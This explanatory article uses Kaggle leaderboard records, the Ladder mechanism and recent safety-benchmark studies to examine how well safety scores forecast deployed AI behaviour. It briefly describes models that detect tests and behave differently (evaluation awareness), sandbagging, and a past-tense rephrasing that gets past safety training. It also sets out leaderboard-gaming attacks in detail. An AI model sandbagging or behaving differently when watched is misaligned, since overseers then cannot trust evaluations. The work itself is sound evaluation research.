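# What Open Competition Leaderboards Reveal About Forecasting Real-World AI Safety Performance

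## How competitions score entries and what a safety case asks of a score

In a machine-learning competition, many people build programs that make predictions from the same data, and an organiser ranks the programs by the quality of their predictions. The best-known host is Kaggle, a website founded by Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner in 2010 and bought by Google in 2017. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reports that it had more than 13 million registered users by May 2023. A typical Kaggle contest gives every entry two scores. Entrants see the first during the contest and can use it to improve their work. The second comes from separate data, on which they get no score until after the deadline. Thousands of entries have both scores, and together they form a large record of how well test results hold up on data that developers could not tune to.

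AI developers face a similar forecasting problem before every release. They have a score on a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers) and want to predict how the system will behave with real users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. In one of its examples, researchers trained language models a little further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

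Companies and governments rely partly on such tests when they decide about releases. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that the gap needs closing promptly. Someone using a particular score needs to know how far off it is likely to be, and why. The consensus is too general to help much with that, but competition records can provide part of the answer.

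### From training data to final ranking

A contest host starts with a dataset for which it knows the right answers. It publishes one part, the training set, with the answers, and another part, the test set, without them. Entrants build a model on the training set, run it on the whole test set and upload the predictions.

Kaggle splits the test set in two before scoring any entries. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), a study of 120 Kaggle contests, describes how the server then scores each upload separately on the two portions. The server posts the score on the public portion to a live ranking, the public leaderboard, and withholds the score on the private portion. Items from both portions are shuffled together in one file, so entrants should not be able to tell which is which. According to Kaggle's *InClass Setup Guide*, written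 for teachers who run contests for their students, hosts can assign each row to a portion themselves; if they don't, the site samples the rows automatically. A staff answer in the forum thread *Explanation Regarding the Selection of Winners* explains that DrivenData, another contest platform, also splits its test data at random.

Before the deadline, each entrant chooses a few submissions, usually two, for final judging. Kaggle reveals the private scores only after the contest closes, and these scores determine the final ranking, called the private leaderboard. The result becomes official once staff have checked that entrants followed the rules, according to Packt's handbook for Kaggle entrants.

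Competitions keep all this secret because entrants may submit many times, and each score reveals a little about the public items. In one contest on predicting voting outcomes, entrants made 35,247 submissions against a public portion of 696 items, or about fifty per item. Someone who keeps every change that raises the public score and drops those that lower it will end up keeping some changes that help only on those 696 items. The resulting inflation is called adaptive overfitting, which means that a score rises because developers used earlier scores on the same test to choose their next version.

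The private portion is mostly safe from this, since nobody gets feedback from it in time to use it. However, entrants have the private items without the answers, and could in principle fit their models to the general character of those items. Roelofs and colleagues assume that this seldom had a large effect. Some newer contests prevent it by publishing only a few sample items and swapping in the real test set when an entrant submits, as Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* describes.

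### Three kinds of hidden test

How much a private score can tell anyone about the outside world depends on where the private items came from.

Most Kaggle contests take items collected from the same source by the same process and split them randomly into public and private sets. The private set is therefore an in-distribution test of whether a score holds up on more items of the same kind.

Forecasting contests usually split their data by time rather than at random. Entrants might build a model of shop sales on data up to June, then get public scores for July and final, private scores for August. If customers changed their habits in August, the private scores would reflect the change. Scores from a random split of the same data would not, because the training data would already include some August days.

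The hidden data can also come from a source that supplied none of the development data, which researchers call external validation. For example, a team might build a model to read chest scans from three hospitals and then test it at a fourth, which has different scanners and patients. The Kaggle contest DecMeg2014, in which entrants decoded recordings of brain activity, did this only in part. The organisers divided the test set's seven people between the public and private scores, so the two scores came from different people but the same experiment.

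Splits by time and by source both introduce distribution shift, a difference between the data used to test a system and the data it processes later. A released AI system always processes later data, and nearly always data from sources its developers did not sample. The random split, which accounts for most of the Kaggle record, is therefore the hidden test that least resembles deployment.

### How a score enters a safety case

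A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, adopted it later, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment", so the claim of safety applies only to that use and setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone must decide what risk is acceptable.

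AI developers are still some way from using full safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward) continues, but described complete safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to treat the safety case as something to write at release, whereas older industries start it during design and maintain it until they retire the system.

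Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to put an AI assistant on its website to answer questions about medicines. One hazard is that the assistant recommends a dangerous dose. The chain decides it can tolerate this in up to 2% of dosing answers, because a pharmacist will read each one before the customer does. The chain then tests the assistant on a benchmark of 2,000 dosing questions and counts 20 dangerous answers, a rate of 1%.

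The claim is that the rate on the website will stay below 2%, and the evidence is the 1% rate on the benchmark. A safety case also needs an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues find at least one published AI safety case in which a claim rests directly on evidence without that argument. Nearly all the difficulty for the pharmacy is in making this argument, which amounts to a forecast that the real rate will be less than double the measured one.

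### Five reasons the forecast can fail

Deployment performance is how the assistant behaves with real customers, questions and troublemakers. The difference between deployment performance and the benchmark score has five parts.

1. Selection on the test. Suppose the team had tried 20 versions of the assistant, each with a true rate of 1%, and kept the one with the fewest dangerous answers. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the winner would show about 12 dangerous answers in 2,000 instead of 20, and it would be no safer than the others. (Versions of one system tend to stumble over the same questions, so the real effect would be smaller.) Adaptive overfitting is what happens when a team does this round after round.
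2. Evaluation noise, the variation in a score that comes from which items happened to be in the test. For a rate p measured on n items, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here is about 0.22 percentage points. A true rate anywhere from roughly 0.6% to 1.5% could easily have produced the 20 dangerous answers.
3. Distribution shift. The benchmark's authors wrote clear questions about common drugs. Customers misspell the names, leave out the patient's age and ask about a product that came on the market last month.
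4. Deliberate attack. Somebody wants a dangerous dose and words the request to get one. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which merely putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past a model's safety training.
5. Behaviour that changes outside the test. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and answer more carefully than it would for a customer. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment.

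Selection and attack both make a score overstate how well the system will perform in use. Noise can make the score too high or too low. So can shift, which makes it too low if customers ask easier questions than those in the benchmark. Changed behaviour can make a test of dangerous abilities misleading. A low score on such a test is reassuring, so a model that underperforms on purpose will appear harmless. Experimenters have observed this behaviour, which is called sandbagging.

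The boundaries between the parts are also a little arbitrary. One could file attack under shift, because an attacker's message is unfamiliar data too. Attack deserves its own entry because an attacker, unlike an ordinary customer, studies the system's responses and picks the next input to make it fail.

### What a public-to-private comparison can measure

Take one contest entry under a random split, and let s be the score it would get on an endless supply of data from the same source. Its public score is s, plus the luck of the public items, plus whatever selection added. Its private score is s plus the luck of the private items. Subtract one from the other and s disappears:

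public score − private score = selection + public noise − private noise

Roelofs and colleagues use losses, where lower is better, so their differences have the opposite sign, but the reasoning is the same. They use the difference between the two scores to approximate the "adaptivity gap", their term for how much reusing a test set has made a model look better than it is.

It is impossible to tell from a single entry how much of its drop from public to private score came from selection and how much from luck. But anyone who knows the sizes of the public and private test portions can work out how large a drop luck alone would plausibly cause. Across many contests, luck tends to cancel out, while selection continues to lower private scores relative to public ones. The winner's private score probably includes some good luck, because the winner is the entry with the highest private score.

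If the private data come from a later period or another source, the difference between public and private scores also includes the effect of distribution shift. That is closer to what a safety case needs, but one comparison cannot separate the effect of the shift from that of selection. Roelofs and colleagues raise this difficulty about earlier research that collected new test sets. The cleanest design would have two hidden sets, one drawn at random from the same data as the public set and one from a later period or another source. The first would measure the effect of selection, and the second would add the effect of the shift.

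Neither kind of comparison measures the effect of attacks or of a model changing its behaviour when it detects a test. A contest host fixes the public and private test items before the entries arrive, so nobody can study an entry and then write an item that makes it fail. Most entries are simple predictive models that cannot detect a test. A model that could would detect one in both portions and behave the same way in each. Both effects are therefore missing from both scores, so the difference between the scores does not measure them.

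The pharmacy chain would therefore benefit from a second set of 2,000 questions that the team had never used. If the assistant again gave dangerous answers to about 1% of them, the chain could largely stop worrying that its choice of version had made the first result too favorable, but it would have learned nothing about how the assistant answers customers who disguise what they are asking for.

The five parts also assume that the benchmark and the website count the same thing. The benchmark counts answers that a marking scheme labels dangerous, but the chain wants to know how many customers come to harm. These counts can differ because some customers will ignore a bad answer and others will misread a good one.

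## Stating what the score is supposed to predict

A checkable forecast has to specify a harm, a unit of use, a group of users and a product. For example, the pharmacy chain could forecast that, in the website assistant's first three months, fewer than 20 of every 1,000 answers to customers' dosing questions will recommend a dose that a pharmacist would mark as dangerous. If a supplier tells the chain that its assistant "scored 90% on a safety benchmark", nobody can check that later as a forecast, because it isn't a claim about what will happen on the website.

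The same failure rate can look very different depending on the unit. If one customer question in twenty is about dosing, 20 dangerous answers per 1,000 dosing answers is the same as 1 per 1,000 answers of any kind. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that expected failures also grow in proportion to the number of queries, so models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected incidents. A model that fails once in 1,000 queries and one that fails once in 10,000 will both usually get a perfect score on a test of 100 questions. Over a million queries, the first would fail about 1,000 times and the second about 100.

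In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made forecasts in roughly this form. They predicted how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in 20 specific ways per 100,000 ChatGPT responses, then measured the rates in real traffic with the same automated graders. They also listed the traffic they left out, including business accounts and conversations with file attachments. For one behavior, using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, a 21-fold underestimate. A benchmark score alone would not have exposed this error, because it doesn't predict a rate that can be checked against real traffic.

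### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. These rates leave out how often real users make each kind of request. The paper proposes a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that make such a request

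A model might refuse 90% of requests for harassing messages and the same share of requests for forged prescriptions. If users ask for harassing messages once in 1,000 queries and for forged prescriptions once in 10,000, the model produces a harassing message in 1 in 10,000 queries (0.1 × 1/1,000) and a forged prescription in 1 in 100,000. On a service that handles ten million queries a day, that is 1,000 harassing messages and 100 forged prescriptions a day, even though the benchmark scores are identical.

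Yu and colleagues applied the formula to refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests. They took the frequency of each kind of request from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These are the results for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
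| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 in 91,000 queries |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1 in 830 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1 in 87 |

(A summary table in the paper swaps the refusal rates and results for violence with those for sexual content. The figures above follow the paper's fuller chart, where the multiplication is correct.) The refusal rates span 17 percentage points, while the exposures differ by a factor of about 1,000.

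Yu and colleagues write that the method preserves the ranking of models, but this is guaranteed only within a category, where the method multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of all the benchmark's requests and Meta's small Llama 3 8B refused 70.9%. But adding up the exposures for the four categories gives about 2.0% of queries for Opus and 1.4% for Llama. Llama's total is lower because it refused more of the sexual requests, which were by far the most common.

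How far to trust these exposures depends partly on how well WildChat represents current traffic. Its users agreed to have their conversations published and may have asked for different things than other people do. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested this by having newer OpenAI models write fresh replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and comparing the rates of bad behaviour with those in ChatGPT's real traffic. The WildChat rates were within a factor of about three on average, but for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

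That is encouraging for ordinary chat, but Sheahan and Carroll replayed whole conversations and did not test the multiplication. The multiplication also assumes that users' requests in a category are about as hard to refuse as the benchmark's. The estimate will be too high if the benchmark's requests are unusually tricky, and too low if users rephrase a request until it works.

### Frequency is not severity

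Claude 3 Haiku's exposure for sexual content is about 1,000 times its exposure for self-harm, but that ratio doesn't measure how much worse one problem is than the other. Yu and colleagues stress that a common, mild harm may matter less than a rare, catastrophic one. Harm also doesn't always grow in proportion to frequency. Because some harms spread from person to person, twice as many failures on extremist requests could do much more than twice the damage. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

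To show how severity could enter the calculation, the paper estimates a yearly copyright bill for a chat service with 1,000 daily users. It multiplies GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate when users try to trick it into copyright violations by the share of queries that look like tricks (1%), the share of complaints that reach court (0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year. Yu and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and the inputs are rough. The 1% covers tricks of every kind, not only those about copyright. The typical award is a midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and a few awards in the millions would make the true average much higher.

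The paper's second example is about American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, an automated grader rated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each below "good" 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because the calculation assigns 59% of users to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. The burden would be useful to a health agency deciding which company to call first, while a parent choosing an assistant would want the rate per conversation.

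### Safety scores that measure something else

A benchmark can be named after the harm it is supposed to predict and still measure something else. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that scores on many of them correlated highly with general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore use higher scores on these benchmarks to present a more capable model as a safer one.

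Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using four safety benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant hostile instructions in material the agent reads, and AgentHarm prompts the agent to carry out harmful tasks. The team tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 with the official code, and measured general knowledge with two exam-style tests, MMLU and GPQA.

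R-Judge turned out to have a serious flaw in its headline metric, F1. This combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Now take a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its verdicts are correct exactly as often as records are unsafe, so its precision is π, the share of unsafe records in the benchmark. Substituting these gives

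F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records and still scored only 0.702, because F1 has no term for safe records cleared. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant answer 0.5, as it should. The formula also shows how much the 0.690 depends on the benchmark's mix of records. If one record in 1,000 were unsafe, which is probably closer to ordinary use, the same program would score 0.002.

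R-Judge's overlap with capability also depends on the metric. Across 20 models, the rank correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records cleared. Outside the four benchmarks, models with more general knowledge did better at retail customer-service tasks (0.60). They did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), though this correlation weakened to −0.16 when the team extended the comparison to 40 models. Safety scores therefore differ in how closely they track capability, and a buyer has to check the particular score.

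AgentHarm gave a more encouraging result. After adjusting for general knowledge, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with disguised harmful requests. The uncertainty is wide (roughly 0.17 to 0.97) with only 19 models. The two tests also measure much the same thing, but that similarity is useful for forecasting because a score has the best chance of predicting an outcome that closely resembles what it measured.

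The score is much less likely to predict a different kind of safety. Among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B ranked first on AgentHarm and last at recognizing R-Judge's safe records as safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an agent can score well by being incompetent. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, had already ranked 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and unrelated rankings would agree at least that much about 94% of the time.

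The benchmarks test different behaviours, so Wang and colleagues do not treat such disagreement as a defect. They also caution against drawing strong conclusions from small groups of models. R-Judge and AgentHarm scores appeared to trade off strongly across their first seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was close to zero across 18 models (+0.02).

### The model and the product

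Most evaluators reach a model through its API, the interface for programmers, while most of the public uses an app or website that adds its own hidden instructions, filters and tools. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes for GPT-5.3 Instant. They put 401 questions from two benchmarks, BBQ (on social bias) and SafetyBench, to both the API and logged-out ChatGPT. On each, they asked every question three times with web search on and three times with it off, for a total of 4,812 responses.

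With search off, ChatGPT got 85.9% of the SafetyBench questions right and the API got 88.5%, so ChatGPT made nearly a quarter more errors. The accuracy gap on BBQ was about the same size. With search on, the order on SafetyBench reversed, as the API fell to 80.6% and ChatGPT to 84.4%. An evaluator who tested the API only without search would have reported an error rate of 11.5% for a model that got 19.4% of the questions wrong with search on.

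Repeating a question also changed some answers. In the least stable condition, ChatGPT with search on BBQ, the three attempts gave differing answers to 21% of questions. Random variation does not explain the whole difference between the API and ChatGPT, because two responses from different routes disagreed more often than two from the same route. The paper also argues that a safeguard is useless if asking again gets around it, but the evidence for this is weak because the whole study recorded only six refusals, all on BBQ. The study covers one model over one week, so the size of these gaps may differ for other products.

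Sometimes a filter produces the entire score. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect 1.00 because moderation software on the API blocked every attack prompt before it reached either model. That protection is real for customers who get the same filter, but the score doesn't show how either model would respond in a product without it.

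### What an imperfect benchmark is good for

People who build safety benchmarks seem to know many of these limits. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality*. The developers hoped that people would use benchmarks to compare models, measure progress and hold companies to account. But those working in industry said they judged deployed products with internal evaluations built from user logs, feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. Another had planned to maintain his, but lost the incentive because he couldn't tell whether anyone was using it. The interviews can't show how common these views and practices are, because the sample was small and recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts and social media.

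Li, Tang and colleagues still want public benchmarks alongside internal tests, with good reason. Benchmarks are cheap and quick, and outsiders can run them without access to private conversations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US standards agency, says that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective but recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

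They can also reveal large differences between models. On *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4, a gap that was large compared with the variation between repeated runs. Even without an exact forecast, a company building a homework helper has reason to question a model that fails on more than half the prompts.

Small changes between successive versions of a model are harder to predict. Williams and colleagues checked whether OpenAI's own test of difficult prompts could predict if a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a release. Even among cases where the real rate changed by at least half, the test predicted the direction correctly in only 7 of 13, about the same as chance. Replaying ordinary past conversations with the new model predicted it correctly in 12 of 13.

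Replayed conversations can miss rare behaviour, though. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI still prefers targeted tests for rare, severe risks. If one customer in a million asks the pharmacy's assistant how to poison somebody, a sample of 100,000 past conversations will probably contain no such request. A benchmark can include 500 such requests and measure how often the assistant helps.

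## Estimating how much repeated testing inflated the score

Even a benchmark that measures the right harm gives an inflated score if developers have used it many times to choose between versions of their system. Kaggle's records are the best evidence of how large this adaptive overfitting usually is. It is typically under one percentage point when the test set has many thousands of items, but the records are much less reassuring for test sets with only a few hundred, as some safety benchmarks have.

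### The adaptivity gap

Take a finished model f and a test set S of n items. The loss on one item is a number for how wrong the model's answer was. With right-or-wrong marking, it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The test loss is the average over the items in S:

L_S(f) = (1/n) × the sum of f's losses on the n items

Let L_D(f) be the average loss on an endless supply of items from the same source, D. The adaptivity gap is the difference:

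adaptivity gap = L_D(f) − L_S(f)

If nobody used scores on S while building f, the two losses differ only because S is a random sample, and the gap averages zero. If a team picked f because it did well on S, the gap tends to be positive. For example, if an assistant gives dangerous answers to 1% of benchmark questions but would give them to 1.4% of an unlimited set of similar questions, the gap is 0.4 percentage points.

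Nobody has an endless supply, so Roelofs and colleagues used each contest's private items as a stand-in.

### What 120 contests showed

The team took every Kaggle classification contest (where entrants sort items into categories) that had at least 1,000 submissions and used one of five common scoring rules. Of the 120 contests, 34 were scored by accuracy, the share of correct answers. The team examined these most closely, at three levels.

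The first level of analysis was a plot of private against public accuracy for every submission in a contest. Public and private accuracy rose together, and in 33 of the 34 contests a line fitted through the points lay close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. If entrants had mostly been fitting the public items, public scores would have kept rising late in the contest while private scores stalled.

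The second level included only the top 10% of submissions by public accuracy, which had probably adapted most to the public items. In two of the four most popular contests, the line still followed the diagonal. In a third, where entrants predicted which insurance policy a customer would buy, public accuracy was about 1 point higher than private accuracy. In the fourth, on speech recognition, it was about 1 point lower.

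At the third level, Roelofs and colleagues examined how much of each difference luck could explain. They kept a submission's total number of mistakes fixed and considered splitting all the test items at random into a public and a private set. The p-value is the probability that such a split would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. If luck were the only cause, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

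In most cases there were more small p-values than expected. The top 10% of submissions had the smallest p-values, followed by all submissions, and then by each team's first submission, made before any feedback. Overfitting would produce this order, so there probably was some.

But even a small effect can produce a small p-value when the test set is large. The insurance contest had 198,856 test items, and at an accuracy of about 55%, luck would typically separate the public and private scores by only a quarter of a point. A 1-point difference is small, but it is very unlikely to be luck. The random-deal model is also too simple, because it deals the items afresh for each submission, while a real contest uses one split for everybody. Many entrants use the same software and make similar mistakes, so a split that is unlucky for one is unlucky for hundreds, and small p-values occur in clusters.

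The test has the opposite weakness in small contests. The voting contest, with about fifty submissions for every public item, came closest to the even spread. Yet with 696 items in each pile, luck typically produces a difference of about 2.5 points for an entry that gets 65% right. An inflation of 1 point would be hard to see. (The paper's main table gives this contest 249,344 public items, which seems to be a slip, since the appendix gives 696.)

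Roelofs and colleagues also averaged public minus private accuracy over all the submissions in each contest. Most of the 34 averages fell within 2 points either way and were spread evenly around zero. Five contests had larger gaps:

| Contest | Public items | Private items | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 852 | 853 | Split not random |
| DecMeg2014 (brain recordings) | 1,745 | 2,313 | Only seven people, split by person |
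| PadhAI (finding text in images) | 90 | 210 | Tiny test set |
| 2019 ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | Tiny test set |
| Review sentiment (Light) | 400 | 100 | Tiny test set |

The worst case was a contest to recognise a floor surface from a robot's motion sensors. Some of the floors sloped, so the robot's orientation revealed its location. The organisers tried to limit this by cutting the recordings into short sequences and assigning separate ones to the public and private sets, so the two sets were no longer alike.

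The team does not count any of the five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best entries, where overfitting should be greatest. This conclusion is convincing for the two contests with uneven splits but less so for the three with very small test sets, since the team also notes that such a test set makes it easier to work out which items are public and overfit to them. Nearly all the large gaps came from contests that teachers and clubs had set up for their own groups, and these contests may get less quality control than Kaggle's prize contests.

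Gaps were generally smaller in contests with more test items, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum, counting public and private items together. They base this number on 32 contests rather than on theory, and say that a reliable recommendation would need broader investigation.

The other 86 contests showed a similar pattern, though Kaggle had not released the item-by-item results needed to calculate p-values for them. The exceptions again had ordinary explanations. Roelofs and colleagues list one contest whose organisers probably split the data by date, another whose private data contained several extreme values that the public data lacked, and a cancer contest in which a team found the test answers on a public website.

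These explanations are good reasons to exclude a contest from a study of adaptive overfitting. They also mean the study excludes distribution shift by design, although the paper suggests that shift may be a more pressing problem than reuse of the test set.

### The Higgs boson contest

An average over thousands of submissions can hide a team that works hard at fitting the public leaderboard. One team did this in the 2014 HiggsML challenge, a Kaggle contest run by physicists on detecting traces of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in simulated collisions. The contest had 1,785 teams, according to its official page.

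Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, report that Lubos Motl's team finished first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. The team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) gives the final rank as seventh and reports that Motl's blog described a script that submitted slightly altered entries five times a day, the most the site allowed. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin plotted the team's score against the share of collisions it selected and found a sharp peak in the public curve that was missing from the private one.

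The public score came from about 100,000 collisions, ten times the suggested minimum, but the scoring rule made the effective sample much smaller. The score was roughly s/√b, where s is the expected number of real Higgs events that an entry selected and b is the number of false ones. Collisions that an entry rejected hardly affected its score, so a few lucky selections could make the score unusually high. A safety team has the same problem if its headline score depends on a small subset of a large benchmark.

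The fall in rank also exaggerates the loss of quality, because the top ten scores were close together. The winner, Gabor Melis, attributed his advantage to nested cross-validation. He repeatedly held back parts of the training data, chose settings on some of them and checked those choices on others, so he needed the public score less.

### Later Kaggle data, and two contests about the future

Bönisch and Losaria extended the comparison to 2025 and found that public and private scores typically differed by 5–10%. This is not 5–10 percentage points of accuracy. For each contest they calculated

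average discrepancy = average of |public − private| / (highest public score − lowest public score) × 100

If public accuracies ran from 50% to 90%, a discrepancy of 5–10% would mean 2–4 percentage points. The formula also ignores the direction of each difference, so good and bad luck add up instead of cancelling, and one terrible entry can widen the range and shrink the result. The figure is therefore a poor measure of inflation, though it helps locate contests where something went wrong.

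In one of these, entrants had to predict a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans. There were only about 310 samples, and the scores were barely distinguishable from those of random guesses, so the public ranking mostly reflected luck.

Optiver and M5, the two cases Bönisch and Losaria discuss at most length, both used hidden data from a later period. In the Optiver contest, entrants predicted closing prices for hundreds of stocks. After submissions closed, the organisers ran the finished models on new market data, and only those results counted for the private leaderboard. Public scores had approached perfection by the deadline, while private scores had improved only slightly.

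In M5, entrants forecast Walmart's daily sales for 28 days. Many multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which improved their public scores. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the previous five years, so they expected the multiplier to keep working. But the usual rise did not happen in June 2016. Some of the public top 100 fell sharply, and some teams that had not adjusted their forecasts climbed between 1,000 and 5,000 places.

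Bönisch and Losaria present both contests as warnings about tuning to a leaderboard. Tuning surely played a part, and near-perfect public scores for stock prices are suspicious. But the M5 multiplier might have done well if June had been normal, so the drop combines the effects of selection and distribution shift. The contests are good evidence that scores can stop predicting performance when conditions change, but they don't help much in estimating the size of the adaptivity gap.

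### The Ladder

Score inflation has been mild on Kaggle, but that isn't guaranteed, because an entrant can inflate a public score without knowing anything about the problem. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a contest with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and then answers each item by majority vote among them. Each kept set matches the hidden answers to the public items slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. After k submissions against n public items, public accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), while expected accuracy on any other items remains 50%.

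The attack works because the leaderboard gives an exact score for every submission. Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, gives out less:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as 1 percentage point.
2. When an entry arrives, the organiser calculates its error rate on the public items.
3. If this is lower than the best published rate by more than the margin, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publishes it as the new best.
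4. Otherwise, the entrant just sees the old best again.

Suppose the best published error rate is 20%. If someone submits an entry with a 19.4% error rate, the leaderboard still shows 20%, so they learn only that the entry was not a clear improvement. If the entry's error rate is 18.3%, the leaderboard changes to 18%.

With a margin of 1 point, the board can change only about 100 times, however many entries arrive. The whole history of feedback is therefore short enough to describe by listing when the board changed and to what. This limits how many different models the feedback could have led an entrant to build, and ordinary statistics can then bound the error on all of them at once. With a suitable margin, the published best score is, with high probability, off by at most a constant times

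(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

For 4,000 public items, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions raises this bound by about 13%. Under full feedback, the same increase makes the attack ten times as effective. The drawback is that halving the bound takes roughly eight times as many items. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n). For practical use, they gave a version that sets its own margin based on how much the new entry's results differ, item by item, from those of the previous best.

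The Ladder can be exploited when data are scarce. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, simulated a dataset of 120 samples and 1,000 possible predictors, none of them truly related to the outcome. The public leaderboard used about 40 of the samples. The simulated attacker submitted a model for each predictor in turn and noted the last one that changed the leaderboard score. The next round tried that predictor together with each of the others, and each later round added another predictor in the same way. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the attacker's public error had fallen to about 0.4, on a scale where guessing the average gives 1, but the error on new data would still be about 1.

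Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed adding noise by publishing the average score over a few random resamples of the public items. With ten resamples, an attacker could no longer easily tell which predictor had changed the score, but with 1,000 the noise was too small to hide it. The fix also fails if the attacker can submit the same entry many times and average the results, so the organiser still has to limit submissions or reject duplicates.

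Even without an attacker, the guarantee is weak for small test sets. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a stricter Ladder that reports only whether each submission improved. With 50 submissions and 7 improvements, about 14 million sequences of feedback are possible. For a test set of 5,000 items, the paper's general formula guarantees that the final score is within 4.7 points of the true score. For 200 items, the margin is 23.5 points, which is too wide to support a claim that the failure rate is below 5%.

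Safety benchmarks often report several scores, which gives developers another way around the Ladder. A new version of an assistant might be worse overall but the best so far on privacy. If the benchmark reports that as a success, the developers learn something they would not have learned from a single total score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that if users may weight the criteria as they like, the test-set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to the order of √k.

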